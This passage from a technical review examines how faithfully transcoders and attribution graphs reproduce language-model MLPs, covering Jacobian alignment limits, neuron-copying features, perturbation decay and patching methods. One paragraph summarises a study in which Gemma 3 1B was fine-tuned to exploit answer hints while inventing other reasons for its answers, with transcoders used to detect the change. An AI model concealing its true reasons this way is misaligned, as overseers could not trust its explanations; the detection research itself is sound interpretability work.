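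Singular values make the limit exact. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices that are perpendicular to one another, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ are their sizes. The squared Frobenius size of the matrix is the sum of the squared singular values. Now let $B$ be any matrix of rank $k$, and let $P$ project onto the $k$ output directions that $B$ can reach. Only the part of $J_M$ in those directions can overlap with $B$, so the cosine between them is at most $\lVert P J_M \rVert_F / \lVert J_M \rVert_F$. No choice of $k$ directions captures more than the $k$ largest singular values do. Therefore

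$$\cos(J_M, J_T) \le \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} .$$

If an MLP's Jacobian had 1,024 equal singular values and the transcoder had 64 active features, the limit on alignment would be $\sqrt{64/1024} = 0.25$. An alignment of 0.9 would require about 830 active features. In the toy model, the identity matrix has three equal singular values, so any single active feature can score at most $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ at $p$, which is the score in the table.

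The singular values of real MLP Jacobians are uneven. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the sparser of two transcoders released by Google has about 47 active features per token. If the MLP's Jacobian had 2,560 equal singular values, the transcoder's alignment with it could not exceed about 0.14. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3, which is possible only if a small number of directions account for a disproportionate share of the MLP's sensitivity.

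Any alignment score for a transcoder should therefore be compared with its limit, not with 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski plot this limit alongside their results and call it the SVD ceiling, after singular value decomposition. They also plot scores for MLPs pruned to as many neurons as the transcoder has active features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the pruned MLPs, which came most of the way to the ceiling. So sparsity keeps any transcoder of this kind from getting near 1, but it does not explain why trained transcoders do worse than the network's own neurons.

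### Mixtures of linear transforms

One way around the limit is to let each active unit do more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP with a set of linear transforms, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The function $\phi$, for example a ReLU or JumpReLU, gates each transform. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_t V_t$, whereas a transcoder feature would write one fixed vector. A transform whose matrix has rank $r$ adds up to $r$ to the rank of the Jacobian but counts as one active unit. In experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ranks ranged from 32 to 512, and the number of transforms doubled each time the rank halved.

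Lindsey and colleagues were partly reacting to how transcoders handle addition. Transcoder features tend to form a lookup table, with separate units for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", although the network may use a simple transformation of the numbers' representations. Like a datapoint feature, a lookup table can give the right answer at every point in the data but have the wrong slopes between those points.

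For a middle layer of Haiku, even the smallest mixtures had a better trade-off between reconstruction error and active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer research model, the mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' alignment also fell as they grew, while the mixtures' alignment was more stable.

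Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to low rank. Low rank does not explain the decline with size, because the limit on rank depends on how many features are active, not on how many there are in total. Larger transcoders may learn narrower features, each fitted to fewer inputs, which would improve reconstruction at those inputs without improving gradient agreement. This explanation would fit both the lookup tables and Olah's toy model, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it. Whatever its cause, the decline is a reason not to expect reconstruction error and gradient agreement to improve together with scale.

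The transforms that improve alignment are harder to interpret. A transform of rank 512 counts as one unit in L0, but understanding what it does means interpreting a large matrix rather than a pair of vectors. Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to say when a transform is active as when a feature is, but saying what the transform does was harder, and some transforms had no clear role. In the extreme case, an unrestricted linear map would count as a single active unit with no limit on rank, but readers would have no way to interpret it.

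Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, arrived at a similar design. They note that with $K$ active features, a transcoder's output always lies in a $K$-dimensional subspace. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense layer of hidden units and gives each sparsely active expert its own linear map from those units to the output. To limit the number of parameters, every expert uses the same base matrix and rescales its output dimensions by different amounts. Rescaling by nonzero numbers does not change a matrix's rank, so each expert's map can have the same rank as the original MLP's. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, this design gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. These results concern outputs, but like the Jacobian comparison, they suggest that the narrowness of transcoder features limits how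 well transcoders can imitate an MLP.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that what alignment transcoders achieve comes mostly from features that copy individual MLP neurons. The neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models are gated, which means that each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction, which is the sum or the difference of its two weight vectors, depending on the sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this direction as the neuron's encoder vector. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron.

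With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 7.2% of all features in the later half of Google's sparser transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, but 53% of the active ones. At layer 22, the alignment of the whole transcoder was about 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski then recomputed this score using only part of the sum of outer products. It was still about 0.3 with neuron features alone, but about 0.05 with only the remaining features. Six transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models showed the same pattern in late layers, with a score of around 0.1 for the remaining features. This score was higher in the last few layers, for reasons that are unclear.

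Part of this follows from the definitions. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so a feature that copies an active neuron must match one of them. The cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines on each side, so a feature just above the 0.7 threshold on both sides matches its neuron's contribution with a cosine of at least 0.49. The 0.05 is more informative, because a feature that isn't a copy of one neuron could still describe the MLP correctly if it represented several neurons that are active together. Suppose that $m$ neurons have perpendicular weights of equal size, and that one feature reads the sum of their input directions and writes the sum of their output directions. Its alignment with the $m$ neurons' joint Jacobian is $1/\sqrt{m}$, the same as for a feature that copies just one of them. The toy model's table shows the case $m = 3$. In this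 idealised case, features that combined neurons would score as well as copies do, but the remaining features in Gemma's transcoders score far lower.

Their training history may be part of the reason. Encoder vectors start training in random directions. In a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained with a fixed number of active features, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their initial directions. Those of the other features stayed closer, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their initial directions. An encoder vector that still partly points in its random initial direction will respond to directions that the MLP ignores, which adds noise to the Jacobian. This doesn't explain every case. In a transcoder with JumpReLU activations, most of the working features moved far from their initial directions, including those that did not copy neurons.

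Initialization affects a transcoder's alignment even where it barely affects reconstruction. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized encoder vectors by copying them from neurons, the transcoders reached the usual loss faster. The share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and Jacobian alignment was higher. Another variant added a loss term that pulled each feature towards a combination of four neurons. It also had higher alignment than the ordinary transcoder, but slightly worse reconstruction error and KL divergence. Reconstruction error therefore does not determine a transcoder's gradients in either the toy model or a real one.

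The evidence is narrower than the paper's title, with its "neurons in disguise", might suggest. The Jacobian results come from Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, and the wider survey covers 13 transcoders for base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The proportion of neuron features varies with the type of transcoder and the threshold. JumpReLU transcoders contain many features that reappear across training runs without copying any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features are. The score is also sensitive to technical choices. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski undid this step; otherwise, in many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with the rescaling weights would have dominated the cosine.

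### Removing the features for addition

An experiment on arithmetic tests whether neuron features matter for behaviour as well as for gradients. In a study published earlier in 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder's 131,072 features and found 87 that write to the same part of the residual stream as the neurons. Of these, 63 had a decoder vector close to that of one of the neurons (cosine above 0.7). The other 24 were only moderately close, and just ten of them were ever active on the addition prompts.

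They then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output in the original network. Removing all 87 features reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons. Removing only the 63 closest reduced it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these are probably artefacts of incomplete training.

That conclusion is doubtful. If the 24 features did nothing, removing all 87 should have had the same effect as removing the 63, yet it left accuracy 45 percentage points lower. The 24 may duplicate part of what the 63 contribute, so that removing either group alone does less harm than removing both. Or accuracy may hide small losses, because an answer stays correct until another token scores higher. The 30.6% figure applies to all 87 features, not to the neuron features alone, which the paper's main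 text does not make clear.

The experiment also tests only half of what a Jacobian describes. Subtracting a feature's contribution removes its decoder vector, scaled by its activation on that prompt, which shows that the network relies on the feature's output. If the feature had the wrong encoder vector but the right activation on those prompts, subtracting its contribution would have produced the same drop in accuracy.

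### Does superposition excuse a poor match?

Olah argues that a perfect match may not be desirable. Under superposition, the neurons that represent one concept also help to represent others. If one concept is active and uses ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that concept and nine small ones for whatever else the neurons represent. The nine small values are a side effect of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling interference rather than mechanism.

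This could lower the score considerably. If the large singular value were 3 and the nine small ones were 1 each, a feature that captured the concept perfectly would have an alignment of $\sqrt{9/18}$, or 0.71. A longer tail of small values would lower the score further, even if the feature still captured the concept perfectly.

However, this argument explains only part of the shortfall in Gemma. A transcoder that captured all the largest singular values and missed only the tail would, by definition, score exactly at the ceiling. Real transcoders score well below it, and below pruned neurons with the same number of active units. Superposition can explain the gap between the ceiling and 1, but the gap between the transcoder and the ceiling needs another explanation. The argument would explain more of the shortfall if some interference were stronger than some of the concepts in use, because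 the largest singular values would then not always be the meaningful ones. Nobody has shown how often this happens.

A better reason for caution about low scores is that Frobenius distance and alignment weight all input directions equally, including those in which real activations hardly vary. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) makes a related point about training image classifiers: matching a network's responses to random perturbations is an inefficient way to transfer what it does, because in high-dimensional data most of these perturbations lead away from anything resembling a real input. A transcoder could have poor overall alignment and still respond correctly to the changes between one ordinary sentence and another. Researchers could check this by replacing the random vector $v$ with the difference between two real activations at the same layer.

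Checking whether local gradients agree would test only infinitesimal steps. Swapping a word or clamping a feature is a much larger change, often large enough to alter which features are active, and the Jacobian at the starting point does not describe what happens then. Shabalin and Piotrowski accordingly list faithfulness under interventions as something they did not measure.

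## Responses to changed inputs and perturbed activations

Researchers have two ways to compare how a network and its replacement respond to larger changes. They can change the prompt for both models, or they can keep the prompt and add the same vector, called a push here, to both models' activations partway through the computation.

### New prompts and pushes

Testing a replacement model on a new prompt puts every layer of the original network into a state that text can produce. This test requires a full replacement model, because a local replacement model's constants fit only one prompt, on which it matches the network by construction.

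Perturbing activations works well with a local replacement because both models start from the same state, so any later difference must come from how they respond to the perturbation. It can also create combinations of activations that no prompt produces, which helps expose a replacement like R4, the small model that gave the right output for every input but read the wrong variable. Researchers disagree about how much such an error matters if no real input triggers it.

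### Why gradients cover only small pushes

A gradient predicts that a push $\delta$ will change a layer's output by $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian at the starting point. For a larger push, the slope can change along the way. If the layer's function $f$ has no jumps, the exact change is

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x + s\delta)\,\delta \; ds ,$$

which is the push multiplied by the average Jacobian between start and end. The absolute-value function has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, so its gradient predicts that a push of −2 will lower the output by 2. In fact the output doesn't change, because the slope is 1 for half the distance and −1 for the other half. A replacement that matched the slope at $x = 1$ could still get this push wrong.

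The formula also shows that a push is less demanding than Jacobian alignment in that it compares responses in only one direction, not all of them. But a push compares them over some distance, while Jacobian alignment does so only at one point, so a replacement could pass either test and fail the other.

Transcoders with JumpReLU features have an additional problem. A feature's activation jumps to zero when its input falls below a threshold, whereas an MLP with a smooth nonlinearity has no such jump. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.2. Lowering the input by 0.1 lowers the activation to 1.1, as the slope predicts. Lowering the input by 0.3 drops the activation to 0, although the slope predicts 0.9.

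Thresholds probably matter even for features that copy the MLP's own neurons. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that such a feature is typically active in only about a third of the contexts where its neuron is active. A moderate perturbation could therefore change the neuron's output while the feature stays inactive, even if the two have nearly the same input and output directions.

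### The whole-model perturbation experiment

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well local replacement models predict the effects of perturbations throughout a network. Their detailed results are for the 18-layer research model. They built a local replacement for each prompt in the usual way and also froze the attention patterns in the original network, so perturbations could not change where either model attended. The original network still used its own MLPs and recomputed its normalisation.

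They then pushed both models at a single token position, using three kinds of push:

- The encoder vector of a feature, added to the residual stream. The replacement is especially sensitive to these directions, because its features read them.
- A random direction, added to the residual stream. Many random directions may fall mostly in dimensions that the network hardly uses.
- A change to a feature in an earlier layer, which alters what that feature writes. Ameisen and colleagues consider these pushes the most similar to what happens on ordinary text.

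Both models then ran forward from the perturbation, and the replacement could activate features that had been inactive on the original prompt. At each later layer, Ameisen and colleagues compared the resulting change in the network, $\Delta_M$, with the change in the replacement, $\Delta_R$. They used cosine similarity and normalised squared error, which also accounts for the size of the changes.

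The error constants guarantee agreement before the push but do not help afterwards. If a transcoder $T$ receives the input $x + \delta$ instead of $x$, its layer's output changes by

$$\big[T(x+\delta) + \varepsilon\big] - \big[T(x) + \varepsilon\big] = T(x+\delta) - T(x).$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ cancels. In the network, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct may also respond to the perturbation, but the replacement model omits that response.

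One layer after the perturbation, cosine similarity was about 0.8 and normalised error about 0.4. For the CLT with 10 million features, cosine similarity at this distance ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of perturbation and the layer. The same CLT has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. This error and the normalised error of 0.4 have different denominators, but the gap between them suggests that the CLT predicts the values of activations considerably better than it predicts how they change.

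The two scores fit together. If the error is divided by the squared length of the network's change, and $\rho$ is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the network's, then

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_R - \Delta_M \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_M \rVert^2} = 1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho \cos(\Delta_R, \Delta_M).$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and the right length ($\rho = 1$), the error is $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, which matches the reported value. The error one layer later could therefore come almost entirely from a difference in direction. For comparison, a replacement that always predicted no change would have an error of 1. Doubling the length of the replacement's response while keeping the same cosine would raise the error to 1.8.

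Some of the agreement may not come from the transcoders, because the residual stream and the frozen attention layers carry a perturbation forward in the same way in both models. If the comparison includes the residual stream, even a replacement model whose transcoders always returned zero would have a cosine similarity above zero soon after the perturbation. Testing that replacement model would show how much the transcoders contribute.

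### Decay with depth

Agreement falls as the effects of the perturbation pass through more layers. If each layer multiplied the cosine similarity by 0.8, for example, it would be 0.64 after two layers and $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ after five. This constant factor is an illustration, not a finding by Ameisen and colleagues.

Cosines multiply in this way if the error at each layer is perpendicular to the true change and unrelated to earlier errors, and if later layers treat errors and true changes alike. In real networks, the cosine may decay more slowly because the residual stream preserves part of the original perturbation, or faster if the errors all turn the change in the same direction. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so two such turns in the same direction would leave a cosine of only 0.28.

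Larger dictionaries (CLTs with more features) did not make the response more accurate. Its direction was about as accurate for every dictionary size, with signs of slightly worse results for the largest. Its magnitude became much less accurate with depth, and larger dictionaries did worse. Larger CLTs for the same network have lower reconstruction error and match its top token more often, so adding features improves some levels of agreement but not this one. In the mixtures-of-transforms experiments, the gradient alignment of transcoders similarly fell as they grew.

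PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarity. PLTs had lower normalised error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit in later layers because their features skip layers, which gives errors fewer steps in which to accumulate. Skipping layers could also explain why CLTs had higher error at first. If the stream is perturbed at layer 10, a CLT feature that read it at layer 3 has already fixed what it will write to later layers, so that part of the reconstruction cannot respond. A PLT recomputes every later MLP output from the perturbed stream.

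The size of the perturbation also affects the comparison because it changes the normalised error. To compare PLTs and CLTs fairly, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature at layer 5 and scaled each perturbation to change layer 6 by a fixed proportion of that layer's magnitude.

### Why size fails more than direction

Ameisen and colleagues suspect the errors in size come from normalisation. A larger perturbation increases the denominator the network divides by, but the local replacement model keeps its denominator fixed.

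In a two-dimensional example, the residual stream is (10, 0) and a normalisation step divides it by its length. A researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, 30 or 100. The table compares the resulting change in the normalised stream when the model recomputes the denominator and when the denominator stays at 10.

| Push | Length of change, recomputed | Length of change, frozen | Frozen length divided by recomputed | Cosine between the changes |
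|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0.77 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| (0, 30) | 1.17 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| (0, 100) | 1.34 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.74 |

Recomputing the denominator keeps the normalised stream at length 1, so no perturbation can change it by more than 2, whereas freezing the denominator makes the change grow in proportion to the perturbation. The error in the size of the change therefore has no limit, but in this example the cosine between the two changes never falls below about 0.71. A deep network repeats the normalisation at every layer, so an oversized change at one layer becomes an oversized perturbation at the next.

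Frozen normalisation denominators may explain part of the error, but every local replacement has them, so they do not by themselves explain why larger dictionaries get the size more wrong. Freezing the network's denominators too, as Ameisen and colleagues did with its attention patterns, would show how much of the error comes from normalisation.

### How the case studies can still succeed

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems to conflict with the many case studies in which suppressing a feature had the effect that an attribution graph predicted. Part of the explanation is that the case studies were a much easier test. The researchers usually changed several related features at once and checked whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried intervening at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. To change the output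 noticeably, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of to zero.

A replacement with a low cosine can pass such a test. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. A replacement with a cosine of 0.33 is far above that level and would often correctly predict whether a strongly affected feature rises or falls. But even if it scaled its response perfectly, it would leave about 89% of the squared change unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. Their replacement predicts effects reasonably well a few layers after a perturbation, but much less well many layers later. Tests of particular edges in a graph are narrower than the whole-model experiment.

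### Prompts unlike the training data

There are few direct measurements of transcoder error on unfamiliar kinds of text, so most of the evidence is indirect. The clearest example is the scrambled malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where error nodes dominate the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues think this happens because the prompt is so unusual. A full replacement has no error constants, so the same failure could make its answer differ from the original model's.

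A graph can also be full of error nodes when the prompt is ordinary. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed attempts to replicate circuit tracing. They report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

The same review describes a failure that prompt-by-prompt testing could miss. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs for addition show lookup tables. To detect the difference, a researcher could move a number's representation along the helix to a point between two whole numbers. A trigonometric mechanism should change its answer gradually, while a lookup table might switch abruptly from one entry to another.

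Features can also apply to only a narrow range of prompts. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Researchers at Goodfire found a CLT feature that promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones, but only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. A graph for this prompt would therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-2 completes the prompt when the war starts in 1745. The reviewers think this narrowness probably comes from how sparsity encourages transcoders to represent computation, and suggest studying graphs for many related prompts together.

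*DifFRACT*, a study of an image generator, measured how well transcoders approximate MLPs when the inputs shift. The generator's MLPs do not receive the step number as a separate input, so each applies the same function at every step of turning noise into a picture. But the activations they receive change from step to step. The researchers gave their transcoders the step number as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error, or needed several times as many active features. These transcoders were trained on every step, so this was not a test on unfamiliar inputs. The result still suggests that a sparse approximation is fitted to a particular range of activations in a way that the MLP is not.

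*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Its adapters are transcoders that approximate how fine-tuning for reasoning changed a language model's MLPs. The researchers tested the replacement models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. These tests require long answers, in which each token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can accumulate. The replacements matched the reasoning model's response lengths and recovered much of the accuracy it had gained from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly left an accuracy gap of about the same size, which suggests that differences in training data caused the gap.

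A hybrid model that shared everything except its MLPs with the reasoning model had accuracy and response lengths close to those of the model before fine-tuning. This helps to show that the adapters were responsible for the results. However, the adapters had an easier task than ordinary transcoders because they had to reproduce only a change to the MLPs. As with the image classifiers, matching averages do not show that the two models solve the same problems.

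Transcoders can also be applied after changing the network instead of the prompt. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The fine-tuned model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned the hints. They then applied CLTs trained on the unmodified model to the fine-tuned one as anomaly detectors. This relies on the CLTs behaving differently when activations are unlike those in their training data. A clear signal would be evidence that something had changed, but its absence would not show that the mechanism was the same.

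### The range that a pass covers

If a replacement model passes a test on new prompts, that is evidence that it would also pass on other prompts of the same kind. It is only weak evidence of how each layer would respond to activations that those prompts do not produce.

Passing a perturbation test supports a claim about how the later layers respond to perturbations with the directions, sizes, starting layers and prompts tested. The claim must also specify how many layers after the perturbation the researchers compared the models. In the 18-layer model, the evidence supports rough agreement on the direction of the effect one layer later, with attention frozen in both models, but not accurate predictions of its size many layers later. The evidence also excludes any effect a perturbation would have by changing attention patterns, which the unmodified network would normally recompute.

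Researchers could measure the range of perturbation sizes over which a replacement model is useful by increasing the perturbation until the normalised error at a chosen layer reaches 1. An error above 1 means that the replacement predicts the network's response less accurately than a model that predicts no change.

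## Tests of the edges and paths in attribution graphs

The whole-model perturbation experiment compared entire states of the network and its replacement, and agreement fell as the perturbation's effects passed through more layers. Researchers who publish attribution graphs usually make narrower claims, such as that one feature activates a second, which then makes a particular token more likely. They can test such a claim by intervening in the original network, but the test is informative only if its result could contradict the graph.

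### From a path to a prediction

Suppose a graph contains a path from feature A through features B and C to a token's logit, with a positive edge at each step. Besides the direct effects given by its edges, the path implies that without A, B would have been weaker, which would have weakened C and made the token less likely.

The original network has no component called A, so a researcher subtracts A's decoder vector, scaled by A's activation, from the MLP's output. The network's own MLPs then compute the later layers. The researcher uses the transcoders after the subtraction only to measure B and C, by applying their encoders to the altered stream.

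*DifFRACT* tests its graphs in the original image generator because the test would be circular if transcoders also computed the later layers. The graph is derived from the local replacement model, so an intervention in that model agrees with the graph by definition. A large intervention could still switch features on or off and so depart from the graph's linear edges, but this would not provide information about the original network.

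In their study of agent memory, Mao and colleagues write that they intervened "on the replacement model", with attention patterns frozen. If transcoders computed the later layers in those runs, the measured effects show which features the replacement model relies on. To show that Qwen-3 relies on the same features, someone would have to repeat the interventions on Qwen-3 itself.

### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

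A PLT feature writes to one MLP output, so its contribution only has to be subtracted there. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so subtracting all its contributions during an ordinary run can remove the same effect twice.

Suppose that MLP 2 writes 1 unit in some direction, and that MLP 3 writes another unit because it reads the first. A CLT feature at layer 1 can reconstruct both outputs by writing 1 unit to each, for a total of 2. A researcher then tries to remove the feature by subtracting 1 unit at each layer as the network runs. The first subtraction cancels MLP 2's unit, so MLP 3 writes 0. The second subtraction takes the total to −1 instead of the intended 0. Ameisen and colleagues call this double counting, and warn that it could compound over many layers.

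Their standard method, constrained patching, avoids the problem by fixing the MLP outputs in advance. The researcher chooses a range of layers, takes the MLP outputs from an unaltered run, and subtracts the feature's contribution from each. The network then runs with these outputs, and only the MLPs after the range respond to the change. In the example, both outputs and the total are 0.

The drawback is that the researcher has to choose where the range ends. If it covers layers 1 to 5 and the intervention weakens another feature at layer 3, the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 cannot respond to that change. After layer 5, the researcher no longer subtracts the original feature's output. Extending the range therefore captures more of the feature's direct effect but blocks more of its knock-on effects.

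Iterative patching recomputes the features at each layer of the range from the altered stream, so it includes knock-on effects within the range. But it computes those effects with the transcoders, which brings back some of the circularity, and errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking graphs because it makes a more precise change.

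### Why direct edges almost always pass

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment with frozen attention is nearly certain to confirm a graph's direct edges. A chain of three features with made-up weights shows why.

In a simplified example without normalisation, features A, B and C belong to PLTs at layers 1, 2 and 3, all at the same token position. Each feature's activation equals its input when that input is positive. A has an activation of 2. The weight from A to B, which is the dot product of A's decoder vector and B's encoder vector, is 1.5, so the edge from A to B is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Other sources add 1, which gives B an activation of 4. The weight from B to C is 0.5 and the weight from A to C is 0.25. C receives 2 from B, 0.5 directly from A and 1.5 from other sources, for a total of 4.

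Removing A subtracts twice its decoder vector from the residual stream. No MLP lies between the point where A writes and the point where B reads, so B's input falls by 3 whatever the MLPs do, and the experiment only repeats the multiplication that produced the edge.

The effect on C depends on the second MLP. In the replacement model, B falls from 4 to 1, so C loses 1.5 through B and 0.5 directly. In the network, the original MLP responds to the altered residual stream, and its response may differ from the transcoder's.

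| Model in which the researcher removes A | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 2 |
| Network whose MLP 2 responds like the transcoder | 1 | 2 |
| Network whose MLP 2 ignores the direction A writes | 1 | 3.5 |
| Either network, with MLP 2's output held constant | 1 | 3.5 |

Only C's value can show that the transcoder is wrong about the second MLP, and constrained patching can remove this evidence. If the patching range includes layer 2, as in the last row, C falls by 0.5 in both networks. An informative test therefore needs a knock-on effect that passes through at least one MLP after the range ends. Recomputing normalisation could change B's value in a real network, but this would test the frozen denominators, not the transcoder.

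*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests indirect effects between features by blocking them. A model that is about to say "accountant" should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graphs, features for the planned word activate features for saying "a" or "an", which promote the right article. But the planned-word features might promote "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planned-word features while holding the model's other features constant.

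With the other features frozen, the effects were much weaker than in the ordinary experiment. Setting the planned-word features to zero did less harm. Multiplying them by five, which had greatly improved performance on "an" sentences that the models had got wrong, now hurt as often as it helped. The models therefore depend on the planned-word features' effects on other features. Because the freeze blocked the other intermediate features as well as the article features, the result doesn't show that the article features carry those effects. Freezing only the article features would be a more specific test.

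Varying the last layer of a constrained patch can also help to locate a path. In a graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features at layer 13 and later. If the graph is right, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should level off before layer 13, then shrink as the patch extends further and blocks the intermediate features.

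### Correlations across many features

Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs without picking out particular paths. On 20 prompts, they used constrained patching to remove each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the network's outputs with and without that feature. They compared three predictors of this effect: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logits, and its influence on the logits, which combines all paths. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by direct edges and then activation.

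The chain of three features shows the advantage of counting indirect paths. A supplies three quarters of B's input, B supplies half of C's, and A directly supplies an eighth of C's. A's influence on C is therefore $0.125 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Removing A does halve C, from 4 to 2, whereas the direct edge alone would predict a fall of one eighth.

For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues removed the source feature and measured the proportional change in the target's activation. They compared this change with the source's influence on the target. The Spearman correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts. This statistic compares rankings, so it is 1 if pairs with more influence always show larger effects, even when the predicted sizes are wrong. In the three graphs they plot, few pairs have high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

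The 0.72 correlation combines nearby and distant source-target pairs, but the nearby pairs are a weak test of the graph. Each patch covered the source's layer and the next two, so a target up to three layers after the source received only the direct effect, which nearly has to match the edge. The network's MLPs could make the effect differ from the graph's prediction only for more distant targets. A separate correlation for those targets would better measure how well graphs predict indirect effects. It might well be lower than 0.72, given how agreement decayed in the whole-model experiment. However, influence includes indirect paths that the patch blocks, which could lower the correlation for nearby pairs even if the graph is right.

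Influence also does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. Suppose A's direct edge to C were −0.5, and other sources kept C's total input at 4. A's influence on C would be 0.4, but removing A would lower C by only a quarter, because A's two paths partly cancel. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared absolute changes, so a target that moved in the wrong direction would count the same as one that moved in the right direction.

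*DifFRACT* reports a related test on 86 graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. In each graph, the researchers chose the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in the input to each of the other 29. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so at most half of the 870 ordered pairs could show an effect. The researchers excluded pairs with neither a predicted nor a measured effect. They later repeated the test on two other image generators.

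| Image generator | Features the graphs explain | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | image stream | 51 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | text stream | 35 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | image stream | 80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | image stream | 80 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The rank correlation varied widely between graphs, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. Pearson correlations, which compare sizes instead of ranks, averaged 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. These averages mostly reflect a few high-influence pairs, which the graphs predict well. Among pairs with low or moderate influence, measured effects can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same predicted influence. A graph's strongest connections are therefore more reliable than the ranking of its weaker ones.

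*DifFRACT* describes its image-stream result as comparable to the 0.72 reported by Ameisen and colleagues, but this is hard to judge because the tests differ. The *DifFRACT* researchers subtracted a feature at one position and let the rest of the generator run normally. Attention patterns could change and every later MLP could respond, which makes the test harder than constrained patching with frozen attention.

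Ameisen and colleagues also divided each measured change by the target's original activation, while *DifFRACT* left the changes in absolute units. Influence is a share of the target's input, and a target with a large total input can change a lot even if the source supplies only a small share of it. Using absolute units could therefore lower the correlation even for a perfect graph. The graphs also came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample.

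### Validating the circuit for 36 + 59

Case studies test specific explanations. In the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches 95 by parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate features for "6 + 9", which activate features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with one group of features indicating about 92, and all the paths together determine the answer.

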